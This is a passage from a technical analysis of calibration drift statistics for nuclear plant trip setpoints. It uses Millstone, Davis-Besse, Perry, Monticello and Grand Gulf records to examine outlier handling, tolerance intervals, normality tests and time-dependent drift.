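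These comparisons are of little use with very few records. If a plant has three drift values from one transmitter and four from another, even a large difference in scatter could easily be chance, so failing to find a difference is almost no evidence that the two drift alike. The case for pooling then depends on engineering reasons, such as identical parts in similar surroundings. A plant might also use records from the same model elsewhere on the site, if the range and conditions are close enough. Otherwise it can use the manufacturer's figures, as Hope Creek's method does for very small samples, or keep the instrument on its old interval until more records accumulate.

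### Millstone and the choice of scale

Dividing by the span assumes that a given drift means the same thing everywhere on the scale. This is a problem for neutron monitors that track a reactor from shutdown to full power. Millstone's monitors cover ten decades, or factors of ten, from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{2}$ percent of full power, on a logarithmic scale that gives each decade the same length.

The monitors automatically cancel a bypass meant for use near zero power. Dominion Nuclear Connecticut wanted to test this function once in the 92 days before a startup instead of every month. In its first drift calculation, it expressed the errors in decades and combined them by the square-root rule.

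The NRC's staff pointed out that most of the company's formulas were valid for real numbers, and asked why it had used decades for the drift, both tolerances and the setpoint. Decades are logarithms, so adding them multiplies the underlying numbers. Two decades plus three decades is five decades, or 100,000, whereas 100 plus 1,000 is 1,100. Squaring causes a similar problem. The square of three decades is nine decades, or $10^{9}$, but the square of 1,000 is $10^{6}$.

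The company redid the calculation in percent of "equivalent linear full scale", a unit from the industry's recommended practice on setpoints that treats the ten decades as a linear scale from 0 to 100 percent. The conclusions stayed the same because the conversion only multiplies every error by ten. For example, errors of 0.03 and 0.04 decades, which combine to 0.05 decades, become errors of 0.3 and 0.4 percent, which combine to 0.5 percent.

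The better justification is that the instrument's output signal rises by the same amount for each decade, and drift in the electronics shifts that signal. The NRC's examples used positions on the scale, but a drift value is the distance between two positions. Such distances can be combined in the usual way as long as the errors arise in the signal.

Engineers still have to be careful when they convert the result back into power, because equal drifts up and down produce unequal errors. A drift of +0.08 decades raises the indicated power by 20 percent, while −0.08 decades lowers it by 17 percent. The error in percentage points also depends on the reactor's power level. At full power, a drift of +0.08 decades adds 20 percentage points to the reading, but at $10^{-4}$ percent power, close to where the bypass should end, it adds only 0.00002 of a percentage point.

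Millstone's records contain 150 drift values from January 2005 to July 2007. Of these, 122 are zero, 14 are +0.269 percent of equivalent linear full scale and 14 are −0.269 percent. Each nonzero value corresponds to a change between $9.4 \times 10^{-5}$ and $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$ percent power, which is about 6 percent of the trip point. If an engineer had divided the same change by an ordinary range of 0 to 100 percent power, the drift would have been 0.000006 percent of span and appeared negligible.

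The company described the subtraction in one order in one part of its calculation and in the opposite order in another. The inconsistency didn't affect the average here, because with 14 shifts each way the average is zero in either order. In a group that drifted mostly upwards, reversing the order would have changed the sign of the average drift.

Only three values occur in these records, so technicians could probably read the trip point only in coarse steps. A zero may therefore mean only that the channel moved too little for a technician to see. Two of the shifts appeared after a single day, which suggests an error in the reading or in the instrument's repeatability more than slow drift.

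## Deciding what to do with outliers

After engineers exclude the records they know to be faulty, a few drift values may still lie far from the rest. These outliers may come from unrecorded mistakes, or they may be real drift, in which case the analysis should include them.

Davis-Besse has a "power/pumps" trip that shuts the reactor down when power is too high for the number of coolant pumps running. FENOC calculated 100 drift values for this trip. When a value came from an interval shorter than 92 days, FENOC usually scaled it up to 92 days. The values have a mean of 0.000249 V and a standard deviation of 0.005772 V, and they range from −0.0202 V to +0.0300 V.

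### The critical-value test

Grubbs' test measures how far the most extreme value lies from the mean, in standard deviations:

$$G = \frac{|x_{\text{extreme}} - \bar{x}|}{s}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean and $s$ the standard deviation of the sample, including the suspect value. The test value is 5.15 for the +0.0300 V drift and 3.54 for the −0.0202 V drift. Both exceed FENOC's critical value of 3.21, so both were possible outliers.

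The limit rises with the sample size, because a larger sample is more likely to contain an extreme value by chance. For $n$ values it is

$$G_{\text{crit}} = \frac{n-1}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{\frac{t^2}{n-2+t^2}}$$

where $t$ comes from Student's t distribution with $n-2$ degrees of freedom. For a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, $t$ is the value that chance exceeds with probability $0.05/2n$. With 100 values, the two-sided limit is 3.38. The one-sided limit is 3.21, and FENOC applied it to both ends of the data. With the lower limit, about one clean sample in ten would appear to contain an outlier, instead of one in twenty.

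The error did not matter here, since 3.54 is also above 3.38. For the 521 values from the trip that compares power with flow, FENOC used a limit of 3.33, which is about right for a one-sided test of 150 values. The formula gives 3.7 for 521 values. Using the lower limit did not matter either, because the two extreme values had scores of 4.48 and 6.55, above both limits.

Plants use several names for this test. FENOC calls it a "T-Test", though it is different from the t-test that compares the averages of two groups. Monticello Nuclear Generating Plant's 2003 calculation, *Instrument Drift Analysis, Barksdale B2T-A12SS Pressure Switches*, uses the term "extreme studentized deviate". This is another name for Grubbs' test, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *Application of the Weisberg t-test for Outliers*.

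Grubbs' test assumes that all the values, apart from any outlier, are independent and come from one normal distribution. The power/pumps data do not fit a normal distribution well. In a normal distribution about 68 of 100 values lie within one standard deviation of the mean, but here 84 do, and the tails are long, so large values occur more often than the test assumes. A value above the limit is therefore a good reason to check the records, but weak evidence of an error.

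### How extreme values hide each other

Every outlier increases the standard deviation, which lowers the test values of the others and can hide them, an effect statisticians call masking. In an invented example, eight drift values are −0.2, −0.1, −0.1, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and a ninth is 3.0. The ninth has a test value of 2.65, above the two-sided limit of 2.22. If a tenth value is also 3.0, the standard deviation rises from 1.01 to 1.27 and the mean from 0.33 to 0.60. Both large values now have test values of 1.89, below the new limit of 2.29, so the test finds no outliers.

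The same thing happened at Davis-Besse, where the third-largest drift in the power/pumps data is −0.0181 V. Its score is 3.18, just below FENOC's limit. Without the two larger values, its score would be 4.02, above the limit.

An engineer could deal with masking by removing the worst value, recalculating the mean and standard deviation, and testing again. FENOC's written method allows this as long as each removal has a basis. Without that condition, the procedure would remove six values in a row from the power/pumps data, with the limit held at 3.21, and cut the standard deviation by 40 percent, to about 0.0035 V. The sixth value is a shift of only 0.006 V over 46 days, which FENOC had doubled by scaling it to 92 days.

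### Both outliers came from one channel

The two extremes in the power/pumps data come from consecutive tests of channel 2. Nobody adjusted the channel at any of these tests:

| Test date | Reading (V) | Drift since last test (V) | Value in FENOC's analysis (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2006 | 4.359 | −0.001 | −0.0013 |
| 14 April 2006 | 4.343 | −0.016 | −0.0202 |
| 18 July 2006 | 4.373 | +0.030 | +0.0300 |
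| 11 October 2006 | 4.363 | −0.010 | −0.0108 |
| 3 January 2007 | 4.364 | +0.001 | +0.0011 |

When a technician makes no adjustment, the same reading is the as-found value for one interval and the as-left value for the next. If that reading is 0.016 V too low and the channel hasn't drifted, the calculated drift is −0.016 V for the first interval and +0.016 V for the second. If the technician resets the channel and takes a new reading, an error in the as-found value affects only one interval.

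A bad reading in April would explain the fall that month and about half of the rise that followed. It would not explain why the channel read 4.373 V in July instead of returning to about 4.36 V. A second error, about 0.01 V in the other direction, would explain the July reading and the fall in October. Slow drift is an unlikely cause because the channel's reading rose by only 0.004 V from January to October. Either two measurement errors or an intermittent fault in the channel would fit the readings.

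The rest of channel 2's history makes a fault more plausible. The channel also made large swings in both directions in 2000, and it produced six of the seven largest drift values in the set. Its standard deviation is 0.0095 V, compared with 0.0037 V for the other three channels combined. When scored against channel 2's own 27 values, the +0.0300 V drift is still above the two-sided limit of 2.9, at 3.1, but the −0.0202 V drift scores only 2.1.

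FENOC kept both values, "due to there being no basis for removal". This was the right decision for the drift calculation, because FENOC had no documented cause for either value. But its account of the test does not mention that both values came from the same channel or describe any search for a cause. That search could sensibly have started with the test equipment records for April and July 2006.

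### The cost of a wrong decision

Removing only the +0.0300 V value would reduce the standard deviation to

$$\sqrt{\frac{99 \times 0.005772^2 - \frac{100}{99} \times 0.029751^2}{98}} \approx 0.00495 \text{ V}$$

where 0.029751 is the distance of that value from the mean. This one removal, out of 100 values, cuts the standard deviation by 14 percent. The drift limit is a multiple of the standard deviation, so it would shrink by about the same proportion. If the shift was real, the setpoint calculation would then allow too little for drift and could place the trip too close to the analytical limit.

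Keeping a false value widens the drift limit and with it the as-found tolerance, so a failing instrument can pass its tests for longer. FENOC's 2008 tolerances for this trip were already wide. The as-left band was 4.360 ± 0.018 V, and the April and July readings both fall inside it. A technician using that band would have had no reason to adjust the channel at either test, even though its reading moved by 0.030 V between them.

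For the high-flux trip, FENOC planned to also check the shift since the last as-left value against a limit of 0.025 V. A similar check on the power/pumps trip would have caught the July reading. Removing the outliers might not have helped, because FENOC's drift allowance for this trip was 0.018 V, more than the 0.013 V it had calculated with both outliers included.

### What the NRC allows

The original EPRI guideline, TR-103335, lists five reasons for rejecting an outlier: a copying error, a calibration error, faulty calibration equipment, a failed instrument or a design deficiency. In their comments on the guideline, the NRC's staff accepted all five, provided that the plant could demonstrate the reason and document it separately for each value. FENOC's *Response to Request for Additional Information Related to a License Amendment* (2000), which concerns the Perry plant, quotes these comments.

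The staff did not accept a statistical test alone as a reason to remove a value. An engineer may use the test only to choose which values to investigate, because some extreme values will be genuine and the test cannot distinguish them from mistakes. The staff also ruled out applying the test more than once, because each removal makes the next value look more extreme, as happened with the six removals from the power/pumps data.

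The quoted comments don't limit how many outliers can be removed. A limit would be awkward when the cause is well documented, because one faulty voltmeter may spoil dozens of readings. It would be more useful if a plant gave "failed instrument" as the reason for removal too freely.

ASTM's standard on outlying observations (2016) similarly says to discard a result with a known fault, whether or not it agrees with the rest of the data. An engineer at a nuclear plant who finds a faulty voltmeter should therefore discard all the readings taken with it, including those that look ordinary. Discarding only the extreme readings would make the plant's instruments look steadier than the evidence supports.

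An unrecorded change in scaling or setpoint is more serious. The NRC staff did not accept it as a reason to remove a single outlier, because it suggests that the records are unreliable in general. The plant may have to reject the entire data set and file an event report with the NRC.

When engineers reject a value, they should write the reason on the raw record and leave the number legible, so that a reviewer can put it back in the analysis and see what changes. For values with no known fault, ASTM says the experimenter should at least report them and say to what extent the analysis used them.

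The staff were particularly concerned about small samples, where removing an outlier may hide a real trend. Removing one value can also make the remaining data look normally distributed when the full set does not. Outlier tests are also less reliable with few values. Pharmaceutical Technology calls the Weisberg t-test the most powerful outlier test for small data sets, but reports a 31 percent chance that it will miss an outlier when the false-alarm rate is 5 percent.

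The staff thought that, with enough data, removing outliers would make the results look only "slightly better". Perry's records suggest that the effect can be much larger.

### Failed instruments at Perry and Monticello

FENOC had 6,088 data points for one model of pressure transmitter at Perry. It removed two calibrations, one from each of two transmitters, with nine points in each. These were less than 0.3 percent of the data, but they had a large effect on the standard deviation:

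| Calibration point | With both calibrations (%) | Without them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the range | 0.615 | 0.381 |
| Top of the range | 1.110 | 0.478 |

Removing the outliers reduced the standard deviation at the top of the range by 57 percent. The NRC had asked whether the plant had excluded any values on purely statistical grounds and, if so, whether this made the analysis more cautious. FENOC admitted that the removal made the analysis less cautious, and that these were the only outliers it had removed without one of the accepted reasons.

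FENOC still had a fairly good argument for excluding the readings. The plant later declared both transmitters failed and replaced them. If it had done so as soon as it found the extreme drift, the readings would never have entered the analysis. FENOC also thought that a wider limit would hide future problems from engineers looking for trends, and that avoiding this mattered more for safety than the extra caution in the setpoint.

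FENOC's argument is weaker because the plant did not replace the transmitters at the time. They drifted a long way while in service, and a setpoint allowance might reasonably cover a recurrence. The argument also assumes that the setpoint and the trend monitoring need the same drift limit. A plant could include the two calibrations when calculating the limit for the setpoint and exclude them from the narrower limit it uses to spot deteriorating instruments.

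Monticello had a similar problem with one of its eight pressure switches. Technicians found the switch malfunctioning on 2 April 1991 and replaced it six days later. The plant's engineers removed the readings from both dates, with clear evidence for doing so. They also removed the previous calibration, from August 1989, because the drift was so large that the switch "had obviously failed" by then.

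That last removal is harder to justify. The switch may well have failed by 1989, but the only evidence the engineers gave for this was the size of the drift they wanted to exclude. The switch also stayed in service for another 19 months. Monticello Nuclear Generating Plant argued that its planned drift-monitoring programme would have caught the failure earlier, so the smaller drift estimate depends partly on that programme working.

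The engineers ran the outlier test only after these removals and found no outliers. Their limit was 4.00 for any sample of more than 150 values. A two-sided test at the 5 percent level would use about 3.6 for 200 values, so Monticello's rule identifies fewer outliers, which is more cautious for a setpoint. The report's conclusion of "no outliers" is correct for the remaining data, but only the earlier pages show that the engineers had already removed the most extreme readings.

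### Outliers with no known cause

At Grand Gulf, engineers run an outlier test at the 5 percent level whenever they review new calibration data. According to Bryant, they check each outlier against a list of causes much like EPRI's and remove it only if one of them explains it. They repeat this until the test finds no outliers or only ones they cannot explain.

Repeating the outlier test conflicts with a literal reading of the NRC's ban on multiple passes. But the engineers need a physical cause for every removal, so they cannot keep trimming the data just because each new extreme exceeds the limit. Repeating the test also helps them find errors that a larger error had masked.

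Unexplained outliers stay in the data. If a device has produced more than one since its last replacement, the engineers review its calibration history and consider replacing it. At Davis-Besse, this check would have led them directly to channel 2.

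## Setting a drift limit from the data

A setpoint calculation needs one figure for drift, but the records supply dozens or hundreds. Engineers summarise them in two parts. The average shift may be a bias, and the scatter around it is the random drift. For the random part they usually calculate a 95/95 tolerance interval, a range that contains at least 95 percent of the population with 95 percent confidence:

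$$\bar{x} \pm K s$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the drift values, $s$ is their standard deviation, and $K$ is a tolerance factor that depends on the sample size. The population is every drift value that such channels would produce, including future ones. If engineers took many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95 percent of the intervals would cover at least 95 percent of that population.

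FENOC kept all its outliers, for lack of a reason to remove them, and calculated these limits for the three trips at Davis-Besse:

| Trip | Values | Mean (V) | Standard deviation (V) | K | K × standard deviation (V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High flux | 93 | −0.000291 | 0.004160 | 2.2468 | 0.009346 |
| Power/pumps | 100 | +0.000249 | 0.005772 | 2.2300 | 0.012871 |
| Power compared with flow and balance | 521 | −0.000094 | 0.003998 | 2.0679 | 0.008268 |

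For the power/pumps trip, 2.23 times 0.005772 V is 0.01287 V, or about 0.13 percent of span.

The tolerance interval is much wider than the confidence interval for the mean, which shows only how precisely the engineers know the average drift. For the power/pumps data, the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 0.0011 V either side of the mean, and 72 of the 100 drift values lie outside it, so it is too narrow to use as a drift limit.

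### Why small samples need a larger factor

If engineers knew the true mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean would contain 95 percent of it. They have only estimates, so $K$ has to be larger. A good approximation is

$$K \approx 1.96\sqrt{\frac{(n-1)(1+1/n)}{\chi^2_{0.05,\,n-1}}}$$

where $\chi^2_{0.05,\,n-1}$ is the value that a chi-squared variable with $n-1$ degrees of freedom falls below 5 percent of the time. It is 3.33 for ten drift values and 77.05 for a hundred.

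Most of the increase guards against a sample whose spread happens to be smaller than the true spread. One in twenty samples of ten values has a standard deviation below 61 percent of the true one. For samples of a hundred values, that threshold is 88 percent. The term $1+1/n$ covers the smaller uncertainty in the mean.

| Number of values | K (two-sided 95/95) | Limit if the standard deviation is 0.005772 V |
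|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.08 | 0.0293 V |
| 10 | 3.38 | 0.0195 V |
| 20 | 2.75 | 0.0159 V |
| 50 | 2.38 | 0.0137 V |
| 100 | 2.23 | 0.0129 V |
| Unlimited | 1.96 | 0.0113 V |

With only ten power/pumps values and the same standard deviation, the limit would have been about 50% larger. Going from ten values to fifty reduces the limit much more than going from fifty to a hundred, so pooling helps a plant most when each instrument has very few records.

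The factor $K$ assumes that the values are independent, but FENOC's 521 values for the third trip include up to six readings from each test. If they were only as informative as 87 separate tests, $K$ would be about 2.26 and the limit would rise by 9 percent, to 0.0090 V.

For a trip on rising power, only upward drift delays the shutdown, so an engineer could argue for a one-sided limit. The one-sided factor for 100 values is 1.93, which would give a limit of 0.0111 V. FENOC used the two-sided factor, which gives a more cautious setpoint and suits a two-sided as-found tolerance.

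The company followed Revision 1 of the EPRI guideline, in which the NRC later found a computational error. Whatever the error was, it did not noticeably affect these tolerance factors, which agree with the standard values to within about 0.2 percent.

### Testing the mean for bias

A sample mean is almost never exactly zero, even when the instruments have no preferred direction. To see whether chance could explain it, engineers divide the mean by its standard error. For the power/pumps trip this gives

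$$t = \frac{0.000249}{0.005772/\sqrt{100}} = 0.43$$

With 99 degrees of freedom, $t$ is significant at the 5 percent level only if its absolute value exceeds 1.98. The high-flux mean gives −0.67, which is also well short of significance.

That does not prove the bias is zero. The confidence interval for the power/pumps mean runs from −0.0009 to +0.0014 V, so a real shift of about 0.001 V per test could easily have gone undetected. FENOC labelled each mean a bias without testing it, and added the power/pumps mean of 0.000249 V to the random part, which increased the total by only 2 percent. Including a mean this small is simpler than deciding whether it is real.

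A pooled mean can also hide a bias in one instrument. High-flux channel 1 drifted down in 13 intervals, up in 2 and not at all in 9. If up and down were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 2 would happen less than 1 percent of the time. The split is somewhat less surprising because this channel was the most uneven of four, but its readings also fell fairly steadily, from 8.361 V in July 1999 to 8.352 V in January 2002, without any adjustment.

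The average shift in channel 1 was −0.0006 V per test, in the safe direction for a high-power trip. This matters little over 92 days, but a steady shift would matter more over a longer interval. At Grand Gulf, Bryant treats drift that is more directional than the original analysis predicted as a possible sign of a failing instrument. Engineers can check for this only if they keep each channel's mean as well as the group's.

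### Checking for a normal distribution

The tolerance factors assume that drift is normally distributed. Engineers check this in several ways, and FENOC used a chi-squared test. It sorted the values into bins by their distance from the mean and compared the number in each bin with the number expected from a normal distribution. Each bin contributes

$$\frac{(\text{observed} - \text{expected})^2}{\text{expected}}$$

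to the total. These are the results for the power/pumps trip:

| Standard deviations from the mean | Observed | Expected | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 to +6 | 1 | 0.15 | 4.82 |
| +2 to +3 | 2 | 2.13 | 0.01 |
| +1 to +2 | 6 | 13.59 | 4.24 |
| 0 to +1 | 36 | 34.13 | 0.10 |
| −1 to 0 | 48 | 34.13 | 5.64 |
| −2 to −1 | 4 | 13.59 | 6.77 |
| −3 to −2 | 1 | 2.13 | 0.60 |
| −6 to −3 | 2 | 0.15 | 22.82 |

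The total is 44.99. FENOC compared it with 8, the number of bins, and concluded that the values were not normally distributed. The usual limit is the 5 percent point of the chi-squared distribution. Eight bins leave seven degrees of freedom, because the counts must add up to the sample size, and estimating the mean and standard deviation from the same data removes two more. The 5 percent point for the remaining five is 11.07. With a limit of 8, the test would reject about 16 percent of samples from a normal distribution.

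A bigger weakness is that the two outer bins contain only three values but contribute 27.64 of the 44.99 total. Because each bin is expected to hold only about 0.15 values, one value adds nearly 5 to the total and two add nearly 23. Yet about one in four samples of 100 values from a normal distribution has at least one value more than three standard deviations from the mean.

Statisticians usually merge bins until each has an expected count of at least about five. Merging the three bins on each side beyond one standard deviation gives counts of 9, 36, 48 and 7. The total falls to 13.7, but the 5 percent critical value for one degree of freedom is 3.84, so the data still fail. FENOC's conclusion was therefore right, although it used a poor version of the test.

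The other two trips also failed, with totals of 47.64 and 178.29. For the trip with 521 values, the bins contain only 520. The missing value is the largest drift in the set, −0.0263 V, which lies beyond the last bin because it is more than six standard deviations from the mean. Including it would make the failure worse.

Two other tests use the sorted values, so engineers do not have to choose any bins. The W test, also called the Shapiro-Wilk test, measures how closely the sorted values follow the spacing expected of a normal sample. Its result is at most 1, and a value too far below 1 counts against normality. Plants generally use it for samples of fewer than 50. For larger samples they use the D-prime test:

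$$D' = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(i-\frac{n+1}{2}\right)x_{(i)}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}}$$

where $x_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest value. For normal samples of a hundred, $D'$ falls between about 274 and 286 roughly 95 percent of the time. The power/pumps values give 235. A result that is too low means that the tails are heavy for the size of the standard deviation, which matches the counts in the bins.

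With hundreds of records, these tests may reject a distribution because of a deviation too small to affect a setpoint. Engineers can then use a coverage plot, which is a histogram of the drift values with a normal curve drawn over it, and find the percentage of values within two standard deviations of the mean. A normal distribution has about 95.4 percent of its values in that range. If the data have at least as many, the engineers may keep the normal model despite the failed test. Otherwise, they widen the curve until it covers enough of the data.

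In the power/pumps data, 94 of 100 values are within two standard deviations, which is slightly too few. An engineer would have to increase the standard deviation by 13 percent, to 0.00652 V, to bring 96 values inside. This would raise the drift limit from 0.0129 V to about 0.0145 V.

### Sharp peaks and heavy tails

FENOC described its data as having a high central peak and a few values beyond three standard deviations. These two features have opposite effects on the limit.

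A few large drifts increase the standard deviation a lot, so the normal curve based on it is wider than the central group of values. If the tails were short, this extra width would make the normal model conservative, because the limit would be larger than necessary for most of the instruments.

Further out, the data instead have more values than a normal distribution predicts. Five values fall outside the drift limit of 2.23 standard deviations, compared with a predicted 2.6, and three fall beyond three standard deviations, compared with a predicted 0.3. A drift limit has to work in this outer region, so the sharp peak gives little assurance that the limit is adequate.

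The formula can be badly wrong, as it is for the neutron monitors at Millstone. Their 150 drift values have a standard deviation of 0.117 percent of scale, and $K$ is about 2.18, so the tolerance limit would be 0.254 percent. But 28 of the values (19 percent) are 0.269 percent, just outside that limit, and the rest are zero. The coarse readings may exaggerate the true drift, however.

Much of the odd shape of the Davis-Besse distribution probably comes from pooling channels. Combining steady channels with an erratic one produces a sharp peak and heavy tails, even if each channel's drift is normally distributed. All five power/pumps values outside the limit came from channel 2. That channel's 27 values alone would give a limit of about 0.025 V, while the other three channels together would give about 0.0085 V. The pooled limit of 0.0129 V falls between the two.

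### What a failed check changes in the setpoint

Because the drift values had failed the normality check, FENOC added drift directly to the as-left tolerance instead of combining the two by the square-root rule. The largest of the three sums was 0.000249 + 0.012871 = 0.01312 V, for the power/pumps trip. FENOC multiplied this by 1.25 to cover the permitted extension of the test interval, rounded the result up from 0.0164 V to 0.018 V (0.225 percent of full power), and used that allowance for all three trips.

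The power/pumps allowable value is 55.1 percent of full power, and the as-left tolerance is also 0.225 percent. Direct addition puts the trip 0.45 percent below the allowable value, at 54.65 percent. The square-root rule would have put it 0.32 percent below. FENOC then lowered the setpoint to 54.5 percent for extra margin, so the choice of rule affected the setpoint less than the rounding and margin did together.

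The calculation relies on the normal model twice, first when $K$ turns the standard deviation into a limit and again when the square-root rule combines that limit with other errors. FENOC replaced the second step with direct addition but kept the first, so if heavy tails make $Ks$ too small, the limit is still too small when it is added to the other errors.

A limit that does not assume any particular distribution provides a useful comparison. Suppose that engineers ignore the signs and sort the drift values by size. The chance that the second-largest of $n$ independent values fails to reach the true 95 percent point is

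$$0.95^n + n(0.05)(0.95)^{n-1}$$

The probability that the second-largest value falls below the population's 95th percentile is just under 5 percent for 93 values and 3.7 percent for 100. The second-largest value is therefore a 95/95 limit for both the high-flux and the power/pumps data. It is 0.0152 V for high flux, which is within the 0.018 V allowance, and 0.0202 V for power/pumps, which is slightly above it.

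That shortfall depends partly on how FENOC scaled short intervals up to 92 days. In the unscaled records, the second-largest power/pumps shift is 0.016 V. The rounding and the 25 percent increase therefore made up for much of the normal model's shortfall, although FENOC had not added them for that reason.

### When errors must be added directly

A mean drift clearly different from zero is a bias, so engineers add it directly. A known bias towards an earlier trip does not delay a shutdown, but engineers should not use it to cancel other errors unless they are confident it will persist.

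Errors with a shared cause should also be added directly, even if nobody knows their direction. Davis-Besse technicians may use the same two multimeters to calibrate both amplifiers in a high-flux channel and then the rest of the channel. If one meter reads high, it affects all three steps, so their errors are not independent and the square-root rule does not apply.

FENOC recognised this but applied it to the wrong pairs. It added the two different meters at each step directly, then combined the three steps by the square-root rule, and got 0.0735 percent of span. By its own reasoning, it should have added each meter's contributions across the three steps first. Each meter is allowed an error of 0.03 percent, and the circuit halves the contributions from the two amplifiers, so one meter's total is 0.015 + 0.015 + 0.03 = 0.06 percent. Two independent meters then combine to 0.085 percent. The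 error did not affect the setpoint, because FENOC replaced its calculated as-left tolerance with the smaller one already in its test procedures.

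## Testing whether drift grows with time

FENOC's drift limits cover an interval of about three months. Before lengthening the interval between calibrations, a plant has to know whether drift grows with time. The NRC's Hope Creek evaluation repeats the 1991 letter's requirement that a plant summarise how it determined the rate of drift with time.

As time passes, the average drift can move away from zero, and the scatter around the average can widen. If every transmitter of one type drifts upwards by 0.02 percent of span a month, the average drift is 0.36 percent after 18 months and 0.60 percent after 30. The scatter can widen even while the average stays at zero, which is what the NRC's staff meant by time-dependent drift. Engineers need to test for both changes because a setpoint has to allow for them.

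A simple model shows what to expect over an interval of length $t$:

$$\text{mean} = \mu t \qquad\qquad \text{variance} = 2\tau^2 + \sigma^2 t + \omega^2 t^2$$

Here $\mu$ is the average creep per month. The error in a single day's reading has standard deviation $\tau$, and it enters twice because each drift value uses two readings. Random wandering adds a variance of $\sigma^2$ each month, and $\omega$ is the spread of creep rates across instruments. If the interval doubles, scatter from reading error stays the same, scatter from wandering grows by 41 percent, and scatter from differing creep rates doubles.

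### The plot

Engineers usually start by plotting each drift value against the time between calibrations. If the points slope, the average drift is changing with time, and if they spread out at longer intervals, the scatter is growing.

At Davis-Besse, FENOC relied on the plot alone. For the high-flux trip, its engineers looked for intervals where drift went mostly in one direction, such as many positive values between 100 and 150 days with no matching negative ones. They found none and concluded that there was "no time dependency to the drift". This check can reveal a change in the average drift over time, but it could miss a growing spread, because the points would still fall on both sides of zero.

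Scatter is also hard to judge by eye when the points are unevenly spread. Of the 93 high-flux values, 73 come from intervals of 81 to 95 days. A group that large usually contains more extreme values than a group of ten, even if the underlying scatter is identical. The plot therefore tends to look widest in the middle, whether or not drift grows with time.

### Grouping by interval

The next test sorts the drift values into bins by interval length and compares the bins. Southern Nuclear Operating Company's *Revision to Request to Revise Technical Specifications* (2002) describes this as the normal technique at the Hatch plant in Georgia, where the company wanted to extend some test intervals from 92 to 184 days. The engineers based their final tolerance intervals on the result. They tested for time dependence only "where possible", probably because some groups of instruments had too few records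 or intervals that were too similar.

The Davis-Besse records are detailed enough to show how binning works. These are the high-flux values before any scaling for time:

| Interval (days) | Number of values | Mean drift (V) | Standard deviation (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 to 75 | 9 | +0.0012 | 0.0024 |
| 81 to 95 | 73 | −0.0004 | 0.0039 |
| 101 to 169 | 11 | −0.0012 | 0.0038 |

An engineer can compare the means using analysis of variance, which divides the variation between the bins by the variation within them. The ratio here is 1.08. The threshold at the usual 5 percent level is 3.10, a ratio that chance alone would exceed in only one data set in twenty. Chance could therefore easily produce the differences between the three means.

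To test the scatter, the engineer divides the variance of drift over the longest intervals by the variance over the shortest. The ratio is 2.4, below the 5 percent threshold of 3.35 for samples of 11 and 9, so this result isn't significant either. The threshold is demanding, though, because the standard deviation for the long intervals would have to be 1.83 times that for the short ones. The average intervals in the two bins are 127 and 58 days, so random wandering would produce a standard deviation ratio of only about 1.5, close to the observed 1.55.

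There is a second problem with the longest bin. Seven of its eleven values come from 2003 and early 2004, when the plant had lowered the trip setting from 8.360 V to 0.320 V. None of the drift values at the low setting exceeds 0.002 V in either direction. Perhaps the channels were steady then, or perhaps the electronics drift less when the signal is small. Only four of the long intervals are at the normal setting, and their drift values are 0, −0.001, +0.002 and −0.012 V. A plant that compares bins should check that they differ mainly in the length of the interval, and not also in the setting or the mix of channels. (The shortest bin has no values at all from channel 3, which had the largest drift.)

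The variance test also assumes normally distributed data, and heavy tails like those at Davis-Besse can upset it badly.

### Regression of drift and of absolute drift

Regression uses the actual length of each interval, so the engineer doesn't have to choose any bins. It fits a line to the drift values,

$$d = a + bt$$

and tests whether the slope $b$ differs from zero by more than chance would explain. The test statistic is the square of the slope divided by its standard error, and engineers compare it with a critical value of F. For the 93 high-flux values, the slope is −0.000033 V per day, which gives an F of 2.7 against a 5 percent threshold of 3.95. One value supplies most of that slope. Without the −0.012 V drift over 168 days in channel 4, it shrinks by about four-fifths.

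Regression software also reports $R^2$, the share of the variation in drift that the line explains, which is 0.03 here. A low $R^2$ is a bad reason to dismiss a trend, because individual drift values scatter widely around their average. With 93 values, a trend with an $R^2$ of 0.042 would be significant at the 5 percent level. A plant that also required an $R^2$ of, say, 0.3 would dismiss many real trends.

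Some methods force the line through zero, on the grounds that an instrument cannot drift in no time. *Calibration Intervals from Variables Data* (Castrup, 2005) does this for measuring equipment in general. Its example has six drift values from intervals of 70 to 173 days. Fitted through zero, they give a slope of −0.0010 mm per day with a standard error of 0.0005. Without that constraint, the slope is −0.0017 mm per day and the standard error more than triples, to 0.0016.

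The extra precision comes from assuming that the line passes through zero. If forty transmitters all had intervals of exactly 18 months and an average drift of +0.3 percent, a line through zero could have a highly significant slope, even though the data included no other interval. The test would show only that the average drift isn't zero. That is worth knowing, and steady creep may well be the most likely explanation, but it isn't evidence that drift grows with the interval.

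Castrup also allows curves instead of straight lines. He warns that curves above the third degree tend to give unstable predictions beyond the longest observed interval, where a plant seeking to extend its calibration interval needs them. His method assumes that the scatter stays constant, so it addresses only the average drift.

To test the scatter, engineers drop the signs and run the regression again on the absolute values, which get larger as the scatter widens. (They also get larger if the average drift moves away from zero. An engineer who wants to test the scatter alone should subtract the fitted average before dropping the signs.)

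For the high-flux trip, the absolute drift rises by 0.000015 V per day, which is not significant (95 percent confidence interval −0.000018 to +0.000048 V per day). The average absolute drift was 0.0022 V over an average interval of 87 days, so growth in proportion to time would give a slope of about 0.000025 V per day. The confidence interval includes both this slope and zero, so on this test the records are compatible with drift that grows in proportion to time and with drift that doesn't grow.

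### Why a missing trend proves little

Calibration intervals at Davis-Besse ranged from 27 to 169 days, but most plants seeking a 24-month cycle have calibrated their instruments at every refuelling outage, so nearly all their intervals are close to 18 months. The precision of a regression slope depends on how widely the intervals vary. If they hardly vary, the test has almost no power to detect a real trend.

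Suppose that a plant has 40 drift values with a standard deviation of 0.5 percent of span, from intervals that average 18 months and have a standard deviation of one month. The standard error of the slope is then

$$\frac{0.5}{1 \times \sqrt{39}} \approx 0.080 \text{ percent of span per month}$$

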